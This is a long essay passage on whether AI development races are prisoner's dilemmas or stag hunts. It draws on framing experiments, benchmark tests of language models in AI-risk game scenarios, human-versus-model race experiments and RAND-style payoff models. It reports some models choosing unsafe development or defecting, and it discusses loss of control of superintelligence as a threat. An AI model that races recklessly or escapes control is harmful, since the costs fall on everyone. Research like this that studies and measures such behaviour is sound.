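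Tore Ellingsen and colleagues, who ran the 2012 experiment in the table, varied the order of play to test whether a game's name changes what players want or what they expect each other to do. In one version, both players chose at once. In the other, the second player saw the first player's choice before replying. That player had nothing to guess, so the name should affect the reply only if it changed what people want. The name made a difference when the players chose simultaneously and none when they chose in turn, which Ellingsen and colleagues took as evidence that it had changed expectations.

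Other experiments mostly support the same conclusion. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, used a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so expectations about the other person's choice cannot matter. The names had no clear effect. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed *more* when the game was called "Wall Street". The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected. (Players may adjust their stated expectations to justify their own choices, so this statistical control is weaker evidence than Ellingsen and colleagues' change to the game.) The reversal also suggests that a name's effect depends on what players think the name means to everybody else.

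Bernold and colleagues' own results are harder to explain this way. They gave each member of a group of four 20 points and multiplied contributions to the pot by 1.6. Each contributed point returned 0.4 to the person who gave it, but if all four gave everything, each would end up with 32. When participants played once, they contributed an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game, and their expectations of each other barely differed. They then played ten rounds with new partners each time. Contributions in the first of these rounds did not differ significantly, but the average over all ten was 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game.

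So a name may do little at first and more as players react to each other. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name encouraged generous people to keep acting generously whatever others did. But they held only two sessions for each name, and players in a session kept meeting each other. A few selfish players in one session could have lowered many others' contributions, which would look like an effect of the name.

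The two explanations can overlap. Some people mind letting a partner down only if they think the partner was counting on them. A name that changes this belief would also change what they want to do. Even so, the evidence that a name changes people's expectations is stronger than the evidence that it changes how much they care about others.

### Language models in safety scenarios

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 1,535 stories about AI risks, each with the payoffs of one of six simple games. They used GPT-5.1 to write the stories from a public database of AI risks and to filter out poor ones. In one story, which has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes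 the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

Cobben and colleagues had 15 models play both sides of every story and counted how often each model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. In battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the coordination game, they only need to make the same choice, and in the game without conflict, their interests align.

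| Game | Average of 15 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| No conflict | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Across all the stories the average was 61%. A low score means different things in different games. A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma is following its dominant strategy, and somebody advising a defence minister might defend that. In a stag hunt, a model that defects is giving up its own best outcome because it doubts the other side. GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 31% of stag hunts. (All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages may not hold for those in use at the end of 2026.)

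When Cobben and colleagues then added the payoffs as numbers to the stories, the share of best total outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, and hardly changed for others. When they removed the prisoner's dilemma stories and left only the numbers, the models defected about 91% of the time.

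This resembles the effect of a name, but a story about autonomous weapons also mentions accidental escalation and moral costs, and a model may take into account people whom the two players' payoffs leave out. Removing the story may therefore change the stakes as well as the wording. Shuffling the order of the options in the coordination game was a cleaner test because it changes nothing of substance. Success fell by 10.5 points on average because some models had been matching each other by picking whichever option came first.

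Another test shows why raising expectations does not always help. Cobben and colleagues added text to the stories saying that the players had exchanged messages or signed an agreement. In chicken, models often drove straight on after reading that the other side would give way. The share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with agreements. This fits the payoffs, since the best reply to a driver who swerves is to keep going. Across all six games, a trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side worked much better, raising the share of games with the best total outcome by 31 percentage points.

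### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played rival companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

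Players also earned points in every round. If both played Safe, each got 1, and if both played Unsafe, each got 2. If only one played Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it did not hurt the rival.

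These rules make it possible to work out what each player should expect to earn by sticking to one choice for a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59.0 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

If players had to commit to one choice in advance, the 10% race would be a deadlock and the other two would be stag hunts. But players could change their choice each round, and a small lead was enough to win. In a nine-round race against a player who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the prize. When the maximum setback risk is 60%, that move carries a risk of just under 7% and gives an expected score of about 103 points. When the maximum is 90%, the risk is 10% and the expected score is about 99, compared with 59 for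 always playing Safe. The temptation to take a small lead was therefore strong at every level of risk.

This may explain why the main prediction failed. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. At 10%, a condition the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. That difference is uncertain because they recruited the groups at different times and the 10% group had a much larger share of South Africans. A separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who would play Unsafe.

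The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that people tended to follow their rival. When a participant had just played Safe, their odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the researchers' planned statistical model, which allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others, the figure was about 1.3 and fell just short of significance.

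The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The experiment provides no evidence about the effect of wording. Every participant read about a "technological race" for "technological supremacy" and chose between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. Only the maximum risk changed. Talk of supremacy may have encouraged people to race, and the word UNSAFE may have discouraged them, but measuring either effect would require a group that read different words.

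It also does not test how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone. A player who expected to lose had no reason to fear a setback, and players had reason to fear a rival's recklessness only because the rival might win the race that way.

### The same race played by models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same race and compared them with the human participants (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

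| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but similar averages can hide very different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People varied much more from one another and responded much less to the risk. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. The humans showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

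Pham and colleagues told the models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk. The boldest description produced 50 to 98 points more Unsafe play than the most cautious one, depending on the model. In people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with Unsafe play. The comparison is uneven because the instructions told the models how to behave, while the human test only recorded a trait. Pham and colleagues also wrote descriptions of executives who believed that rival companies could gain only at each other's expense. This comes closest to a test of zero-sum belief, but they reported no results for it.

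In one experiment, researchers varied the wording of the game, though only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model. They kept the rules fixed, presented the game through eight different stories, and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The stories changed the share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe, but had no effect when Q did. The model also failed a test of whether it understood the game, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time. Its choices probably reflect sensitivity to the prompt more than any view about the race.

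### From the laboratory to governments and companies

Players in these experiments usually know almost nothing about each other, so the game's name is one of their few clues to how the others will play. Governments and large AI companies have years of evidence about their rivals' spending, products and past conduct, so a name should change their expectations less. They also have months to think and staff to check the payoffs, whereas players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5.

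Repetition could also have the opposite effect. If a competitive description leads one side to make an aggressive move early, the rival may treat that move as evidence and respond to it long after the description has stopped mattering. Liberman and colleagues' players continued to cooperate less in the Wall Street Game as the rounds went on, and in Zurich the difference appeared only with repeated play. Even institutions that deliberate carefully can get into such a spiral if each responds sensibly to what the other has done.

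In a laboratory game, the experimenter chooses the name, so it contains no information about the other player's plans. But when a president or chief executive describes AI development as a race, those words may reveal what the speaker intends to do, and a rival can reasonably take them seriously. Political language could therefore influence rivals more than the experiments suggest, although they may also discount it as talk for a domestic audience.

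How much a change of language could help depends on the payoffs. In a stag hunt, each side would hold back if it expected the other to, so words that raise their confidence in each other could change what they do. In a deadlock, such words would make no difference, because both sides prefer to race. In chicken, the same words could make matters worse, because a side that expects its rival to give way has more reason to press on.

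## What a shared catastrophe does to the payoffs of a race

In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, a reckless player risked only their own winnings. If a company or government lost control of a very powerful AI system, its rivals would probably suffer too. Several groups of researchers have used mathematical models to study whether this shared danger gives competitors a reason to hold back. Some conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and others that it is a stag hunt, mostly because they make different assumptions about whom a disaster would harm and when.

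### Trading safety for speed

Most of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

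A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/µ, and winning instead of letting the rival win is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between the teams. But the team wins half the time, and when it does, the chance of disaster is now 0.01 higher. These effects balance when s = µ/(2e). If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity makes complete safety the best choice for both. With n teams, the effects balance at µ/(ne), so five teams with an enmity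 of 1 would choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

The surprising result is about information. The table gives the chance of disaster when two teams race, in two examples calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

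When the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the weaker one has nothing to gain by overtaking it. At an enmity of 1, its safety level can be no higher than its lead, so a team that leads by 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risks, but they are less likely to win. In both examples, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this is always so. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on µ and e.

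This is a weaker argument against transparency than it may seem, because the information in the model is about who is ahead, and the teams have no agreement to keep. Information about whether a rival is honouring an agreement could have the opposite effect.

Armstrong and colleagues also limit how bad a disaster can be. At an enmity of 1, a team gets 0 whether it loses or a disaster happens, so a team that expects to lose has no reason to fear a disaster. Later models allow a disaster to be worse than defeat.

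### How a shared cost makes the race general-sum

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the disaster as a separate harm, added to the outcome of winning or losing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who work at the American research organisation RAND, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first, so a country that holds back still pursues AGI, but more carefully.

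The first country to build AGI gains A, and the other gains B by adopting AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both suffer the same catastrophic loss, c.

The table gives one country's expected payoff in each outcome, using the illustrative values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

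| Outcome | Expected payoff | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 76 | 66 | 51 |
| Both race | (A + B)/2 − c | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| It holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 44 | 34 | 19 |

When c is zero, the two countries' payoffs add up to A + B in every outcome. The game is then constant-sum and therefore strictly competitive, because the countries' choices affect only who is more likely to get A and who is more likely to get B. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 60, the same as if both had held back.

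When c is greater than zero, the payoffs add up to A + B if both countries hold back and to A + B − 2c if either races. Both then prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so no rescaling can make the game zero-sum. Only the shared loss from racing has this effect, because without it the game is strictly competitive however large the prize for coming first.

A small shared loss makes the game general-sum without changing what the countries do. If the rival holds back, racing raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 16 in the example, but the country also loses c. When c is 10, racing is still the dominant strategy, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries get 50 instead of 60. When c is above 16, a country does better to hold back if its rival does, and the game becomes a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call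 a coordination game.

Even then, the best reply to racing is to race. A country whose rival is racing gets 16 more by racing than by holding back, and the table shows the same difference for every value of c. Both countries pay c if either of them races, so c cancels out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar cancellation in a model where countries decide when to deploy AGI.

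This makes worst-case reasoning harmful to both countries. When c is 25, the worst possible payoff is 35 from racing and 19 from holding back, so the maxmin action is to race. Two countries that reason this way each get 35 when they could each have had 60.

Suppose a country believes its rival will hold back with probability q. If c is 25, holding back is worth 60q + 19(1 − q) and racing is worth 51q + 35(1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above 64%. More generally, q must be above 16/c, which is 94% if c is 17 and 16% if c is 100. When c is just above 16, where one game switches to the other, restraint is possible but very fragile, because a small doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice.

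### What the RAND result depends on

The rule that racing is always the best response to racing depends on c being the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose that one racer lowers each country's payoff by 10 and two racers lower it by 30. Racing alone still yields 66 and holding back alone 34, but mutual racing now yields only 30, so the game is chicken. If the reductions are 25 and 45 instead, racing alone yields 51, holding back alone 19 and mutual racing 15. Each country then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so the game is harmony.

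A second racer may add little danger if the first AGI settles the contest, because then only the winner's mistakes matter. Otherwise, two racers are plausibly more dangerous than one, since two hurried projects have two chances to go wrong.

The model also assigns no catastrophic cost to the baseline pace. If AGI is dangerous however carefully people build it, that part of the danger belongs in every row of the table and cancels out when a country compares its options, so c should measure only the *extra* danger from racing. Somebody who thinks AGI is very likely to end in disaster at either pace should therefore use a small c, and would find a prisoner's dilemma. Their case for restraint would have to rest on not building AGI at all, an option this model does not include.

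Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime, which can make restraint stable even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with c = 10, the payoff from racing alone is 6 higher than the payoff from mutual restraint. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 0.67 more per round under mutual restraint than by racing alone. That could happen if racing diverted money from profitable uses of AI. If the countries can change pace, each can also threaten to race permanently if the other starts racing, but this only works if they can detect a breach.

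### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Opponents of treaties often claim that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an agreement would be unstable because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive lead. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. If building a superintelligence means using it, a country that waits has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of disaster is well above 50%.

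A philosophy teacher replied to both in August 2026 with a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. In its model, the alternative to racing is to refrain from building superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. The winner loses control with probability q, in which case both get D, a large negative number.

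A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W + qD. This exceeds the 0 from mutual restraint only if q is below W/(W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the loss. Below that probability the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt.

| How bad disaster is compared with how good winning is | Probability of disaster at which the game switches |
|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% |
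| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

Ash's figure of 50% is therefore right only if a disaster would be no worse than winning would be good. The post regards a ratio of 9 as conservative, since a disaster could mean extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and the post concludes that by their own estimates an agreement should be possible. But whether the switch happens depends on the ratio as well as the probability. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a disaster would be five times as bad as winning would be good is still in a prisoner's dilemma, because their switch comes at about 17%.

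The value of losing does not appear in the formula, because the temptation to break an agreement depends only on how winning compares with mutual restraint. The post's inference that fear of defeat can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma is therefore correct, but fear of defeat can still make the stag hunt harder to solve. Say that W is 10, D is −90 and q is 20%, so the game is a stag hunt. If losing is worth −10, a side should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is worth −30, it has to be at least 62% sure. Aschenbrenner's worry about a breakout still matters in a stag hunt, because the possibility of a breakout makes each side less confident that the other will hold back.

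A reader objected that winning could be as good as a disaster would be bad, if the winner's values shaped the whole long-term future. The reader doubted that real leaders think this way, but suggested that some might race because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. Either motive would raise W, and with it the probability at which the game switches.

The reader also thought that defeat might be fairly mild if the winner shared many of the loser's values. If the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing, and the risk of disaster is low, the game can be a deadlock. For example, if W is 10, losing is worth −2, D is −90 and q is 1%, each side expects about 3 from mutual building and 0 from mutual restraint. Both would turn down a treaty because mutual building is better by their own values.

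*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions the prisoner's dilemma on other grounds. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the RAND model, smaller benefits would mean a smaller gap between A and B. If A were 60 instead of 100, the shared cost at which the game becomes a stag hunt would fall from 16 to 8, so a cost of 10 would be enough. The second point does not fit a game in which both countries choose at the same moment, because neither can then influence the other. Over a longer period it could matter a great deal. With c = 10 and A back at 100, a country that expects its rival to copy whatever it does would get 60 from holding back and 50 from racing, rather than the 66 it would get from racing alone.

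### When one side is ahead

The RAND model gives both countries the same chances. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one state can have a lead, and both choose between racing and pausing. A pause is a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible, so a state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of losing control. If the winner paused, there is none. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and loss of control costs both states C. (W here is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. It is not the W of the forum post.)

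Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds. The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck matters fairly little.

| World | What happens | C if the states are level | C if one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
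| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The Trust world is the stag hunt, and the Preemption world includes the prisoner's dilemma. The other two worlds have no counterpart in the RAND model. In Subversion, the leader is so likely to win that it can be careful, while the laggard has a real chance only if it cuts corners. More trust between the states would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

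In Safe Harmony between level states, each state pauses even if the other races. This can happen because the danger depends only on how careful the winner was. If both states race, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of losing control is 15%. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18% and the risk falls to about 12%, since the paused state might still win. Pausing makes sense only if C is above 8.9, because the state gives up so much of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by less than three percentage points. In the RAND model, holding back alone does not reduce the danger at all, so no value of c is high enough to justify it.

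The truth could lie between these assumptions. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser of a race might later build its own superintelligence, in which case the danger would remain even if the winner were careful.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier here too. If W is 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8. Doubling σ, which stands for technological uncertainty, has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, and σ determines how much the result depends on luck instead of speed. A higher σ therefore gives states less reason to race because speed matters less to who wins. The formulas don't cover what states would do if they doubted that superintelligence was possible.

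The 15% risk is also a rough guess. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The researchers estimated the overall danger, but the figure in the model should be the difference between the danger of racing and the danger of pausing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more likely to serve states' interests because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the government AI safety institutes that followed it. These are good evidence of growing concern. But C is the perceived harm relative to the value of a safe victory, and governments may have come to value victory more over the same years. If both rose at the same rate, C would not change.

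### When survival comes first

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two premises that supporters of a race already accept: superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. It argues that if these premises are true, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile, for three reasons.

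To defeat a nuclear power, a superintelligence would have to overcome that country's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw one being developed would have reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. The rival might not attack if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be close and nobody would be far enough ahead to take time for safety.

The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. Such a leap would leave developers very little time to learn how to control the system. Finally, a system that could overpower foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, which they could use to end the democracy that the country had raced to protect.

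Losing control would hurt everyone, like c in the RAND model, but a coup would mainly hurt the country that won. If a country would suffer a harm only by racing, it has a reason to hold back even when its rival races. In the example above, any such harm greater than 16 would be enough. But the officials who decide whether to race might also be the ones who would gain power at home, and they may not count a coup as a harm.

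Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their example, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table gives the 2 to the state that cooperates, presumably by mistake, since that would make cooperation the dominant strategy. If the racer gets the 2 instead, a state should cooperate as long as it is more than 11% sure that the other will. This fits their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

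Their other example is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned with survival would then build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. Whether imperfect verification is good enough therefore depends on how the danger of building compares with the danger of coming second.

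Their conclusion also depends on the premise that states want survival and not dominance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead finds a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that each country subtracts its rival's capability from its own, which makes being ahead valuable in itself.

Industry leaders' statements about their own preferences do not establish which game they are in. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

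But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so they too would advocate a pause that bound everyone. If its rivals had paused and it could carry on without being caught, a company in a stag hunt would still pause, while a company in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on. Amodei's doubt about enforcement fits either game, since companies might break an agreement to get ahead or because they fear that somebody else will.

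## Misjudging what the rival wants

Two countries in a stag hunt both want mutual restraint, but they may race anyway if each doubts that the other will hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, with the shared catastrophic cost set at 25, each country gets 60 if both hold back and 35 if both race. If only one races, it gets 51 and the other gets 19.

### How much confidence restraint requires

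With these payoffs, a country does better to hold back only if it is more than 64% sure (16/25) that its rival will too. A belief that is only slightly too pessimistic can therefore leave both countries much worse off. Suppose each country thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back. Each then expects 43.6 points from holding back and 44.6 from racing, so both race and end up with 35. If each had put the probability at 70%, both would have held back and got 60. Racing also seems to confirm the doubts that caused it, because each country sees its rival race and has no way of knowing that the rival would have preferred not to.

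Believing that the rival prefers mutual restraint is not enough either. If a country is 70% sure of this but thinks such a rival has a 10% chance of racing out of fear, it puts the probability that the rival holds back at 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, just below the threshold. The country then races partly because of what it thinks the rival thinks about it, which is a second-order belief (a belief about what another party believes or wants).

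Governments could also misjudge how much their rival fears a disaster. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, but acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the game. Suppose both countries put c at 25, but each thinks the other puts it at 10. A country that puts c at 10 is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever its rival does. Each country therefore expects the other to race, and races too, even though both fear a disaster enough for mutual restraint to be stable.

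### Gains at our expense, but not at theirs

Psychologists have found this kind of error in ordinary people. *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs* (Roberts and Davidai, 2022) reports seven studies covering countries, negotiators, political parties and coworkers. People were more likely to believe that others succeed at their expense than that they succeed at others' expense. Americans, for example, thought that the United States loses when China gains, but that the whole world, including China, gains when the United States does.

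Taken literally, these two beliefs contradict each other. If the United States gained, China would gain as well, and then the United States would have to lose. The beliefs are consistent only if people have different kinds of gain in mind, such as China gaining by copying American technology and the United States gaining by inventing it. Some gains might work that way, so the Americans' answers alone do not prove bias. The results on political parties are better evidence of bias, because Republicans and Democrats can't both be right. Members of each party believed that their own party benefits everybody while the other party benefits only its own voters.

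The asymmetry appeared only when people's own side was involved, not when they judged how other parties relate to each other. It was stronger in people who felt more threatened, and reassuring them about their own side's strengths eliminated it. Tolkin (2022) links the asymmetry to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. That would explain why people's own side has to be involved, but it does less to explain why reassurance eliminates the asymmetry.

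Pomeroy reports in *The Damocles Delusion* that a sense of their country's power makes people perceive more threat. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and a large body of texts from American foreign policy elites during the Cold War. Pomeroy argues that feeling powerful leads people to rely on gut feelings and existing beliefs. A secure lead might still reduce zero-sum thinking, since believing that a rival gains at your expense is different from feeling that the rival is dangerous. But a government that builds a lead in AI to feel safe may not feel any safer once it has one.

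### Overestimating other people's zero-sum beliefs

People who do not hold a zero-sum belief may still act as if they did, because they attribute it to the other side. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2025) examined this in 12 studies with a total of 2,615 participants. In seven of the studies, people overestimated how zero-sum other people's beliefs were, on both direct and indirect measures.

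Most statements on zero-sum scales have no clear right answer, but researchers can check a guess about other people's answers by asking those people. This check is imperfect because people may play down their own zero-sum beliefs, which sound ungenerous, and a correct guess about those beliefs would then look like an overestimate. The indirect measures reduce this problem but may not remove it.

Yang and colleagues attribute people's overestimation of others' zero-sum beliefs to thinking about others in the abstract, as purely self-interested agents, instead of as particular people with mixed motives. A survey and an experiment supported this explanation. Three further studies found that this overestimation made people less cooperative, in abstract games and in more everyday situations.

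These participants were judging other people, not governments. "China" and "the United States" are about as abstract as another party can be, so the same mechanism could well affect how people think about them. Governments also have specialists who study the rival for a living, but discussing the evidence in a group is not a reliable cure. In a large experiment described by Kertzer, groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. (Resolve is a willingness to stand firm, and a rival can be resolute without being aggressive.)

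Abbe (2026), in a monograph for the American national security community, warns that deliberately imagining the rival's point of view can also amplify a conflict instead of resolving it. Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary, while American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto China. An analyst who asks "What would I do in their position?" may therefore learn more about their own thinking than about the rival's.

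### The security dilemma and the spiral

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied similar mistakes in the history of war and diplomacy. His 1978 article on the security dilemma describes how a country that tries to make itself safer often makes others less safe, and so provokes them into responding. Abraham and colleagues note that the problem is worse when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. This distinction is difficult to make with advanced AI. A government can use a model that finds flaws in software to repair its own systems or to break into a rival's, and the rival cannot tell which it intends from the size of its data centres.

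In a 1976 book, Jervis described how this can become a spiral. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too. If the rival then arms, the government concludes that the rival cannot be acting out of fear and must be hostile. It arms in response, and the rival reasons the same way. Roberts and Davidai's results suggest that this mistake is easy to make because people who think their own side's success is good for everybody won't expect it to alarm anyone.

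A security dilemma can arise even when neither side misjudges the other. Two governments could understand each other's present aims perfectly and still worry about who will govern the other country in ten years, or about what it will want once it is stronger.

### Plous's perceptual dilemma

During the Cold War, researchers often modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a simple version, in which building weapons costs 1 and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither government wants to take anything, building alone brings only the cost, but each may still believe that the other would like to seize the 2.

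| Outcome for a country | What each believes the rival's payoffs are | What both countries' payoffs really are |
|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 1 | −1 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −1 | −1 |
| The other builds alone | −2 | −2 |

Each government believes that its rival will build whatever happens, so it builds too, since building would leave it at −1 and holding back would leave it at −2. Both end up at −1, as they would in a real prisoner's dilemma. In a real prisoner's dilemma, though, both would build even if they understood each other perfectly, whereas here an accurate belief about the rival would make restraint worthwhile.

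The psychologist Scott Plous called this kind of situation a perceptual dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he argued that it described the nuclear arms race better than a prisoner's dilemma did. He based this on a survey of the United States Senate, a survey of people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and a review of both sides' political declarations.

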